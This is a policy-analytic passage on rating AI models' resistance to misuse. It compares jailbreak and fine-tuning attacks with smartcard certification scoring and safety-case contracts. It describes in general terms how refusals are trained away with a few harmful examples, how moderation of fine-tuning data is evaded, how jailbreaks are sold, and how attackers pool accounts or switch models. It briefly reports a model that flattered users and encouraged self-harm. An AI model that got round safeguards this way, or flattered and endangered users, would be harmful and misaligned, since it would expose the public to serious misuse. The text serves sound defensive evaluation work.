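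A developer that relies on a budget of 1,000 requests per attacker should therefore test that limit too. It could give a red team a fixed sum and count how many accounts the team can open and keep. Since a lawful red team can't buy stolen identities, the developer would have to add an estimate of their cost.

Even perfect identity checks wouldn't stop people from pooling their efforts. If 50 strangers each send 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is the same 39%, and whoever succeeds can share the jailbreak with the others. The relevant budget is therefore the total across all attackers, which grows with their number even if each obeys the limit.

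Attackers can also move to another company's model. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that public safety depends on the weakest of the leading models, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Banning an attacker from Claude Fable 5 does little to protect the public if the attacker can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. Anthropic's claim about its own model could still be true, but no developer can enforce a budget on its competitors' models.

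## Fine-tuning rights and open weights

A query budget assumes that the model stays the same while an attacker tests it. If she can fine-tune the model, she may be able to train its safeguards away. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it without permission.

The older standards have no close counterpart to this. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and an IEC capability level applies to a product that is configured correctly. A customer who retrains a model creates a product that no evaluator has examined. An attacker who tampers with a smartcard changes only that card, whereas someone who alters a model can share perfect copies. A smartcard manufacturer also wouldn't sell customers a tool for rewriting the card's defences. AI developers sell fine-tuning because honest customers want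 it, for example to improve a model at a specialised task or to fix the format of its answers.

### Four grades of fine-tuning rights

| Rights | Safeguards that survive | What the provider can observe | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | All of them | Requests and answers | The account, or the model itself |
| Hosted fine-tuning, screened data | Filters and account bans; refusals may weaken | Requests, answers and, before training starts, the training data | The account, the training job and the altered model |
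| Hosted fine-tuning, no screening | Filters and account bans; the customer can train refusals away | Requests and answers; the training data only if someone checks it later | The account and the altered model |
| Possession of the weights | Only those built into the weights, until the attacker changes them | Nothing | Nothing, though it can stop offering new copies |

In the two hosted grades, the customer uploads example requests and answers, and the provider trains a separate version of the model on them. *Surgery* (2026) explains that this version stays on the provider's servers and that the provider is fully responsible for its safety. The provider can therefore still filter the altered model's answers, review suspicious conversations and delete the model. As Zhang notes, developers of hosted models can also update their filters, withdraw access or shut down the whole system.

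According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers on the uploaded examples before training and reject the dataset if too much of it looks harmful. They may also test the fine-tuned model. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers paid OpenAI about $17 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and $38 on another, and the log indicated that OpenAI had run a safety evaluation.

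Trained refusals are the weak point of hosted fine-tuning. Providers don't repeat their expensive safety training after a customer fine-tunes a model, so they implicitly assume that refusals will survive, as *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), however, fine-tuning removed the safeguards of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers train, despite the companies' moderation systems. *TamperBench* (2026) also describes harmful training data that gets past such moderation. A provider that claims to resist attackers with fine-tuning access therefore needs to attack the fine-tuned models, because the number of datasets it rejected doesn't show whether the ones it accepted were harmful.

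### What the provider loses with the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but an attacker would keep using the old one.

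Like a thief, someone who downloads the weights can also switch off any filters, and nobody sees her requests.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. In the smartcard rules' terms, only the first person has to discover the attack, and everyone else can reuse it by downloading a file. Downloading takes so little effort that the model would fail at every Common Criteria level.

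In his talk on jailbreaks, Davies said there had been "much, much less progress" on safeguards when attackers can manipulate the weights directly. The published summary of the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but Davies didn't give that figure in the talk.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in capability. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An ability that a closed model offers only behind filters may therefore be available without filters in an open-weight model about half a year later.

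### How little training removes refusals

By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could suppress a model's refusals, and that even harmless examples could weaken them. Much of the later work is about whether developers can prevent this.

Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including harmless fine-tuning, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully compliant, specific and convincing. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%, because an attacker gains little from a compliant model that can no longer answer correctly.

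The most effective attack on each model produced a score above 0.74. Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), but a larger model was also vulnerable. In a separate test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

The researchers also tested seven training methods meant to make refusals last. The inventors of several methods had assumed weaker attackers, so the researchers also tested two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened attack. This attack used at most 64 training steps (updates of the weights, each based on a small batch of examples), and only 2% of its training data was harmful.

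| Model and defence | Weakened attack, no defence | Weakened attack, with defence | Full attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

Someone who has the weights has no reason to stop after 64 steps. But a provider of hosted fine-tuning can limit the number of steps, and its screening may catch most of the harmful examples. Booster might therefore be worth using on a hosted version of Qwen3-8B, even though it is nearly useless on a published one.

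### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If an attacker can always remove an open-weight model's refusals, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI investigated this before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), defines the attacker unusually clearly. The attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but lacks the skills and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.

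The researchers played this attacker using OpenAI's own training tools. They trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking, using 264 exercises from security competitions.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

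| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%, but below o3; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Below both human experts and o3 |
| Four biology tests by an outside organisation, SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
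| Professional-level hacking exercises | Slightly better than before fine-tuning, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

Retrying did not seem to be an easy way to overcome the model's weak hacking results. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

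OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a different type of bounded claim from the ones about jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues accepted that their attacker would defeat the model's refusals, and claimed only that the resulting model would still not be capable enough to cross the threshold. This kind of argument works for open weights because it doesn't depend on the provider monitoring or enforcing anything, but it stops working once the modified model can cross the threshold.

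The researchers may also have underestimated their attacker. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that the attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to existing open models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach the High threshold without any single release adding much.

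### Leaving the knowledge out

A refusal leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where a little training can expose it again. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that this protection lasts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on all the data and some without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the target topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

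They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the same topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a defence added after the main training to disrupt how a model processes harmful material.

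However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if an attacker gave them a document containing it. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge, so they don't show how well filtering would protect a leading model.

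A milder form of filtering appears to have had little effect on gpt-oss's biology ability. OpenAI removed some harmful material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. But when Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without these cuts, they found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it. It seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity.

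In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations reported a less encouraging result for biological models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some already filter out viral data.

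The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The largest filtered model was also worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though most of that loss came from one family of viruses.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered ones. At the rental prices assumed in the paper, the computing time cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, about $14 for one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

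The cost rises with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even 100 times the cost would be under $8,000, within the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 attacker. The tests measured how well the models predict, not how much they would help someone cause harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that data filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

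### Can a number of training steps serve as a bound?

Developers of defences often claim that a model resists fine-tuning for a certain number of steps. The number resembles a query budget, but the amount of work in a step varies. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step covered up to 32,768 tokens, while in the protein study it covered 262,144, eight times as many. A developer could double the number of steps its model resists just by halving the batch size used in testing.

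Fine-tuning steps are also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in that paper that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little. A limit of 10,000 steps therefore excludes hardly anyone who could run 100.

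Published figures may not hold up under independent testing either. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences of the same kinds withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Part of the reason is that small changes in the training settings can defeat a supposedly resistant safeguard, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes, so a claim of resistance to N steps holds only for the settings tested.

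An attacker may not need any training steps. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences against fine-tuning and found that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate from generally below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

A limit on training steps can still be useful for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider controls the training and can stop it. But the provider has to count the steps across all of a customer's jobs, including further training of a model the customer has already fine-tuned.

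For open weights, access to data may be a better limit on attackers than the number of fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents for their attacks. The collection and its accompanying tests had cost their creators more than $200,000. Assembling a similar collection might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, compared with the $50 for computing. Genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to obtain.

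This protection disappears if the data is public, as most protein sequences are. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data as well as filtering it. Their results offer some support for this, because models trained without data on a family of viruses generally didn't learn to predict its proteins from other families.

A developer of an open-weight model could combine these limits in a claim such as "An attacker with the weights, $10,000 and only public documents has less than a 5% chance of restoring more than half of the knowledge we removed." A red team could test this by spending the money on fine-tuning or anything else it chose, and by supplying documents along with its questions. The claim would cover only people who start from the original weights. If one better-funded attacker restored the knowledge and published the altered model, everyone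 else could download it.

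## Why a rating expires

Anyone who publishes an altered model has done the hard part of the attack for everyone who downloads it. Smartcard evaluators allow for this by scoring discovery and reuse separately and adding the scores, as in the fingerprint guide. ENISA considers the distinction essential for smartcards because an attack that took months to work out may be easy to repeat once a script is online. A rating can therefore go out of date even if the product hasn't changed.

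### Points for discovery and reuse

Discovering an attack produces step-by-step instructions. Evaluators assume that a different attacker then follows these instructions on another copy of the product. They often estimate how hard this would be instead of carrying out the attack. The developer can challenge the scores, and if the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

| Factor | Grade | Discovery | Reuse |
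|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
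| | Critical+ | 9 | Impractical |
| Access | Fewer than 10 copies | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |

Open samples can add further points, but only for discovery. The total determines which attackers the product resists, and a product that scores below 16 gets no rating:

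| Product resists attackers up to | Lowest total required |
|---|---|
| Basic | 16 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 |
| Moderate | 25 |
| High | 31 |

Three weeks of work score 3 points for discovery but 6 for reuse. ENISA doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense because only the first attacker has to discover the attack, while everyone who reuses it has to spend the time again.

Reusing an attack scores zero if the first attacker extracts a secret that every copy of the product shares. For example, a manufacturer might store the same master key in the permanent memory of all its cards. Once someone has read the key from one card, the instructions for attacking the others include the key.

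Under the ENISA rules, certification bodies also agree on a date after which evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise spent inventing a technique. Suppose experts from several fields needed five months to invent a technique and break a chip with it, which scores 13 points for time and expertise. After the agreed date, evaluators count only the work of adapting the technique to this chip. If one expert can do that in under a week, the score for time and expertise falls to 7. A chip that had just reached High with 31 points would drop to 25, which is Moderate.

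### Scoring a universal jailbreak

The first jailbreak in this table resembles the ones experts at the UK AI Security Institute found in six or seven hours. The second is much harder to find.

| Factor | Found within a day | Much harder |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: time | Under a day, 1 | Over a month, 5 |
| Discovery: expertise | Expert, 5 | Multiple experts, 7 |
| Discovery: knowledge | Public, 0 | Sensitive, 4 |
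| Discovery: access | Fewer than 10 accounts, 0 | Fewer than 10 accounts, 0 |
| Discovery: equipment | Standard, 1 | Standard, 1 |
| Reuse: equipment | Standard, 2 | Standard, 2 |
| Reuse: all other factors | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 19 |

The first total is seven points below the lowest band. The second jailbreak takes a team of specialists more than a month and requires inside information, but the model still gets only the lowest rating, Basic. Both scores are low because anyone with a computer can paste in the finished text, whereas repeating an attack on a chip may take days of work and a laboratory.

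Even an extremely difficult jailbreak can't score much higher if people can reuse it this easily. Suppose finding one takes over four months, experts from several fields, more than 100 accounts and several kinds of bespoke equipment, but no inside information. The total is 25, at the bottom of the Moderate band. The scale also hardly distinguishes weak safeguards from strong ones. Raising the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours adds one point.

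These results correctly reflect how easily jailbreaks spread, but the thresholds come from experience with chips. O'Donoghue (2026) warns in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for, because few accepted alternatives exist. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices. The smartcard method concentrates on physical attacks, while makers of connected devices worry more about remote attacks that work on many devices at once.

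The method also adds few points when an attacker must overcome several obstacles in a row. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected part of a Qualcomm phone chip that combined four flaws, each worth 6 to 8 points for discovery. Evaluators score the whole attack once, using the highest grade of expertise and equipment. If one expert needs just under a week for each flaw, each flaw alone would score 8, but the complete attack would score only 9. The same problem would arise when rating a chatbot with several layers of safeguards.

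In other cases, the scale could be too generous to a chatbot. ENISA treats an attack as impractical, and gives the product the highest rating against that attack, if discovering it would take 2,000 copies of a card (or fewer, for cards made in small numbers). At $10 each, 2,000 chatbot accounts would cost $20,000. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that intermediaries already create pools of fraudulent accounts and resell access to them. A scheme that counted accounts the way ENISA counts cards could therefore give its highest rating to a chatbot that an ordinary criminal gang could afford to break.

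### Published techniques and cheaper tools

An attack's expertise score for discovery drops by 3 points when somebody publishes a procedure that less skilled people can follow. A research paper about the attack doesn't immediately lower the score, because ENISA counts someone who can carry out an attack from a newly published paper as an expert, and someone who follows a detailed existing procedure as proficient.

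A rating can also become outdated because attack tools get cheaper. As a guide, ENISA classes equipment as specialised if it costs between €10,000 and €200,000, and as bespoke if it costs more. If the price of a necessary tool falls from €210,000 to €190,000, the attack loses 2 points for discovery and 2 for reuse. That could move a chip from 24 points, the top of the Enhanced-Basic band, to 20, which is Basic. ENISA expects to revise its tables as tools become cheaper and computers faster.

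The reuse score assumes that the first attacker shares everything with other attackers. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminal gangs may keep a profitable attack to themselves. With AI models, criminals who won't share an attack may sell it. According to ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), services selling jailbreaks appeared on criminal forums in 2024, and unrestricted models had been on sale there since 2023 for about $100 a month, though the quality varies. A buyer needs hardly any time or skill, so the worst case is a reasonable assumption for AI models. Sellers also have a reason to hide a jailbreak from the developer, who would block it.

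### When AI supplies the expertise

Expertise accounts for 5 of the 9 points in the easier example and 7 of the 19 in the harder one. If an attacker can get that expertise from an AI system, the rating may no longer be valid.

The best evidence comes from attacks on computer networks. In February 2026, ANSSI described generative AI as a useful learning aid for less experienced attackers, but doubted that most models could find unknown software flaws quickly or in large numbers. That assessment was soon outdated. In July, the Paris Peace Forum reported that people were increasingly using models to find new flaws automatically and to turn security patches into working attacks, and that this had cut the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation from weeks to days or hours.

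The same report cites evaluations by national AI security institutes of the longest hacking tasks that models can reliably complete on their own. At the start of 2026, that length was doubling about every four months, though an estimate three months earlier had put the doubling time closer to eight months. The length would grow eightfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with almost threefold at the slower one. Models tested in spring 2026 were ahead of even the faster trend.

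One model also became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without human help, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%. The network had no live defenders, so the result shows what the model can do to a weakly defended system. In real attacks, people still direct most of the work.

The evidence is more mixed for attacks on a model's safeguards, which none of these figures measure. The UK AI Security Institute has automated the search for universal jailbreaks, but its testers found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had run its own very large automated search. AI clearly helps with this work, but nobody has established how much human expertise it can replace.

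For the harder jailbreak, if one proficient person with an AI system can replace the team of experts, the expertise score falls from 7 to 2 and the total from 19 to 14, so the model loses its Basic rating. If the AI also cuts the time from over a month to under a week, the total falls to 11.

An evaluator could count the AI system as equipment. ENISA's definition of bespoke equipment includes tools whose distribution is controlled, so the system could count as bespoke if only vetted customers can use it. That would raise the total from 14 to 18 and restore the Basic rating. But once a similar model is free to download, the system becomes standard equipment and the total drops back to 14. If open-weight models lag as far behind at finding jailbreaks as they do at cyber tasks, the Basic rating might last only about half a year.

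The smartcard rules have no agreed answer to this yet. O'Donoghue's group has listed AI agents as a new topic to consider when rating how long a software attack takes.

### Patches, bans and monitoring

Attacks can also become harder after certification. O'Donoghue notes that manufacturers often can't update smartcards easily, or at all, whereas connected devices get regular patches. The developer of a hosted model has even more control, because it can change the model for all its customers at once.

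A fast patch mainly protects against reuse. Suppose a developer blocks the easier jailbreak before a second attacker can use it, and the second attacker has to find a new one. If this takes an expert most of a day, reuse scores 9 points instead of 2 (3 for time, 4 for expertise and 2 for equipment), which raises the total from 9 to 16. The model now resists Basic attackers, although the first jailbreak was no harder to find.

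This calculation assumes that the developer notices the jailbreak at once and that a small variation on it won't get past the patch. Both assumptions are optimistic, since the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had patched in GPT-5.6.

Bans can raise the score by forcing each attacker to use up accounts. If both discovery and reuse take more than 100 accounts, the easier jailbreak gains 9 points and reaches 18. But accounts can be very cheap, so an evaluator should check what 100 of them cost before awarding these points.

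How much a ban helps also depends on what the attacker wants. In ENISA's example, an online system deactivates a lost card's individual key within days, so extracting that key is impractical if it takes a week. If the card contains a key that the whole system uses, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A chatbot account is like the individual key because a ban makes it useless, but a ban can't take back instructions for a weapon that the chatbot has already given someone.

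These protections last only as long as the developer maintains them. If it cuts its monitoring team or raises its request limits, attacks become easier even though the model hasn't changed.

### Switching to an easier model

FAR.AI pointed out that a thief who wants the money in a particular account has to break the card that protects it, but someone who wants help with hacking can try another model.

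Suppose three models could help an attacker equally well, and finding a jailbreak takes 400 hours for the first, 40 for the second and six for the third. She can use the third, so she needs only six hours, even if the first developer improves its safeguards until a jailbreak takes 800. If the third developer improves its safeguards until a jailbreak takes 100 hours, she needs 40, because the second model is now the easiest to jailbreak. The company with the best safeguards can therefore do little to protect the public from this attacker by improving them further.

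The smartcard rules don't cover this situation. ENISA's rule on sibling products covers attackers who practise on a similar product, but not those who abandon the certified product for another.

The Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models, although it doesn't say how much has moved. Developers can't see what people ask these models, so they lose evidence about how attackers work. Strict safeguards on hosted models might therefore push some misuse to open-weight models, where nobody can monitor it.

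Strong safeguards still matter, most of all when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can do, because the attacker then has no alternative until an open-weight model can do the same. Some attackers may also lack the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model themselves, though they may be able to buy access from someone who can.

If a competitor's model is less protected against misuse, the claim that "this attacker can't get this kind of help" is false, though a developer's claim about its own model can still be true. Anyone assessing the risk to the public needs ratings for all comparable models, including those that are free to download.

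### How certificates age

European Commission (2025) rules normally limit an EUCC certificate to five years. Eurosmart (2022), a digital security industry association, points out that identity documents are usually valid for ten years, so their manufacturers have to renew the certificates several times.

When a certificate's holder assesses a new vulnerability, it recalculates the attack potential where applicable. If the attack is now within the range the product is supposed to resist and the holder can't fix the problem, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. National authorities also check at least 4% of certificates each year, which they choose according to risk. Random checks at that minimum rate would give a certificate only about an 18% chance of being checked in five years.

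When the threats change but the product stays the same, the original laboratory can repeat the vulnerability analysis, reusing any earlier results that still apply. Under the amending *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025), if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue one with a different scope.

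The same amendment made the second version of the smartcard rules binding. The rules include a catalogue of known attack types that evaluators must at least consider, which ENISA updates as attacks develop. Updates can be slow to take effect. A group of national certification authorities endorsed the second version in March 2025, but it did not apply until the end of December. It covers only evaluations and reassessments that begin after that date, so an older certificate keeps its rating until someone starts a reassessment.

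### When to rate a model again

Five years is far too long for a rating of an AI model's safeguards. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in that period. A limit of six months would be more reasonable, with a new rating sooner if something important changes.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model or changes a filter | The safeguards as a whole, since a change to one layer can expose another |
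| Someone publishes a jailbreak or a detailed procedure for finding one | That attack and variations on it |
| A new AI system is much better at finding jailbreaks | The full search, with testers using the new system |
| A more similar open-weight model becomes available | Attacks that testers develop on that model |
| The developer changes its request limits, monitoring, identity checks or fine-tuning rights | Every claim that relied on the old arrangements |

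If a comparable model becomes easier to misuse, the risk to the public should be reassessed, but a new rating isn't required.

Developers update hosted models so often that a complete evaluation after every change would be impractical. The European rules distinguish *minor changes*, which don't weaken the assurance a certificate provides, from *major changes*, which might. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives examples to help manufacturers tell them apart. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one, and a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability usually counts as major. Under these rules, a developer that blocked new jailbreaks every day might need a new evaluation each time.

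EUCC offers a way round this problem by letting a laboratory assess the manufacturer's patching process as part of the original certification. The manufacturer may then release a patch for a critical vulnerability straight away, as long as it sends the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation within five working days.

An AI developer could similarly rerun all known attacks automatically after each update and have an outside team review the changes every month. But a model may pass the reruns only because the developer has patched it against those particular attacks, so each new rating also needs a search for attacks the developer hasn't seen.

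## Writing an attacker class into a safety case

A developer that has to renew a security claim every few months should write it so that another team can check each part separately. An assume-guarantee contract makes this possible. Suppose a *supplier* hosts a model, and a *deployer*, another company, sells a chemistry tutoring app that uses it. With invented limits, their contract could read:

"If an attacker has at most 100 hours, $5,000 and 10,000 requests, sees only the text of the model's answers and can't fine-tune the model, she has at most a 1% chance of getting useful answers to more than half of a fixed list of 100 harmful requests."

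| Clause | Who enforces it | How someone would notice a breach | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests | The deployer for each customer, the supplier across all apps | Logs that link several accounts to one person | A red team's attempts to open and keep extra accounts |
| 100 hours | Nobody | Usually only in an investigation afterwards | Records of past plots, expert estimates |
| $5,000 | Nobody | As for hours | Costs of past plots, prices on criminal markets |
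| Text answers only | The supplier | Automatic checks of what each interface returns | Results of those checks |
| No fine-tuning | The supplier | An unexpected training job, or signs that someone has copied the weights | Account permissions, an assessment of the supplier's defences against theft |
| At most a 1% chance of success (the guarantee) | The supplier, through its safeguards | A jailbreak that someone reports, sells or uses | Red-team attempts with the full budget |

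No company can enforce the limits on time and money, because nothing alerts it when an attacker spends $6,000. These two clauses are estimates of how much time and money attackers will spend, so the supplier should leave a margin, for example by giving its testers 200 hours and $10,000.

The supplier and the deployer have to enforce the request limit together. If an attacker signs up for ten apps that use the same model and sends 10,000 requests through each, she has made 100,000 requests, but every deployer's logs look normal. Only the supplier can add them up, and only if the deployers pass on something that identifies the customer. The contract should require deployers to pass this on.

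The guarantee covers a share of the list because one harmful answer is seldom enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that such harm "requires a chain of successful steps". But a request whose answer would be far more dangerous than the rest needs its own limit, because an attacker could get that answer and still fall short of half the list.

The 1% figure is the most expensive part to support. About 300 testers would each have to use the full budget and fail, which would take 30,000 hours and up to $1.5 million in expenses. Real tests are much smaller. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. That is only 17 budgets of 100 hours, and 17 failures with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 16%. If the testers were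 much better than the attackers in the class, the attackers' own rate would be lower, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

Developers often leave out the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the RAND security levels for using the word "likely" without giving a probability.

### A breach that nobody noticed

The contract also needs to state that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the weaker type of attacker that the filters were meant to stop.

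Nobody noticed for eleven months that the filters were off, because the setting that switched them off also switched off the logging. In IEC 62443 terms, the achieved level had fallen below the capability level. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

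Anthropic had a check for this type of failure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes regular tests that send identical prompts to the model on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service, to confirm that the filters block the same content everywhere. The tests didn't cover the contractor platforms. A supplier therefore needs a complete inventory of the ways to reach its model, and a test that doesn't rely on the logs of the system under test.

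### The novice in Clymer's safety case

A contract can exclude attackers who exceed its limits, but a safety case has to account for them because they can still do harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguished two types of safety case against misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. An *inability* case rests on the claim that the model can't do the harm, while a *red-teamed* case rests on the claim that the safeguards are good enough even though it can. They wrote that red-teaming could measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

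The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, from May 2025, is an attempt to make that connection. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or dollars per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could exceed that amount only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- With the safeguards and the developer's policies in place, its help to novices stays below that amount.
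- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

The first claim, about everyone outside the attacker class, rests only on experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities, so the detailed calculations that follow cover only novices. To support the third claim, the developer cites its own commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, however, an internal setting removed safeguards without any attacker being involved.

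A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A *misuse attempt* is a novice's effort of more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm, and the model assumes that shorter efforts never succeed. The calculation uses three relationships:

| Name | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time-cost curve | The chance that an attempt succeeds, given how long the novice works on it | Experts' estimates and tests of the model's capabilities |
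| Willingness-to-pay distribution | How much time novices will spend on an attempt | Experts' estimates |
| Safeguard evasion cost curve | How many harmful requests a person gets answered, given the time spent evading safeguards | The red team |

The red team has several advantages over novices. Its members can start with the easiest requests, buy jailbreaks on black markets and submit answers for marking as often as every five minutes. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. The testers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since owning shares might tempt them to go easy on it.

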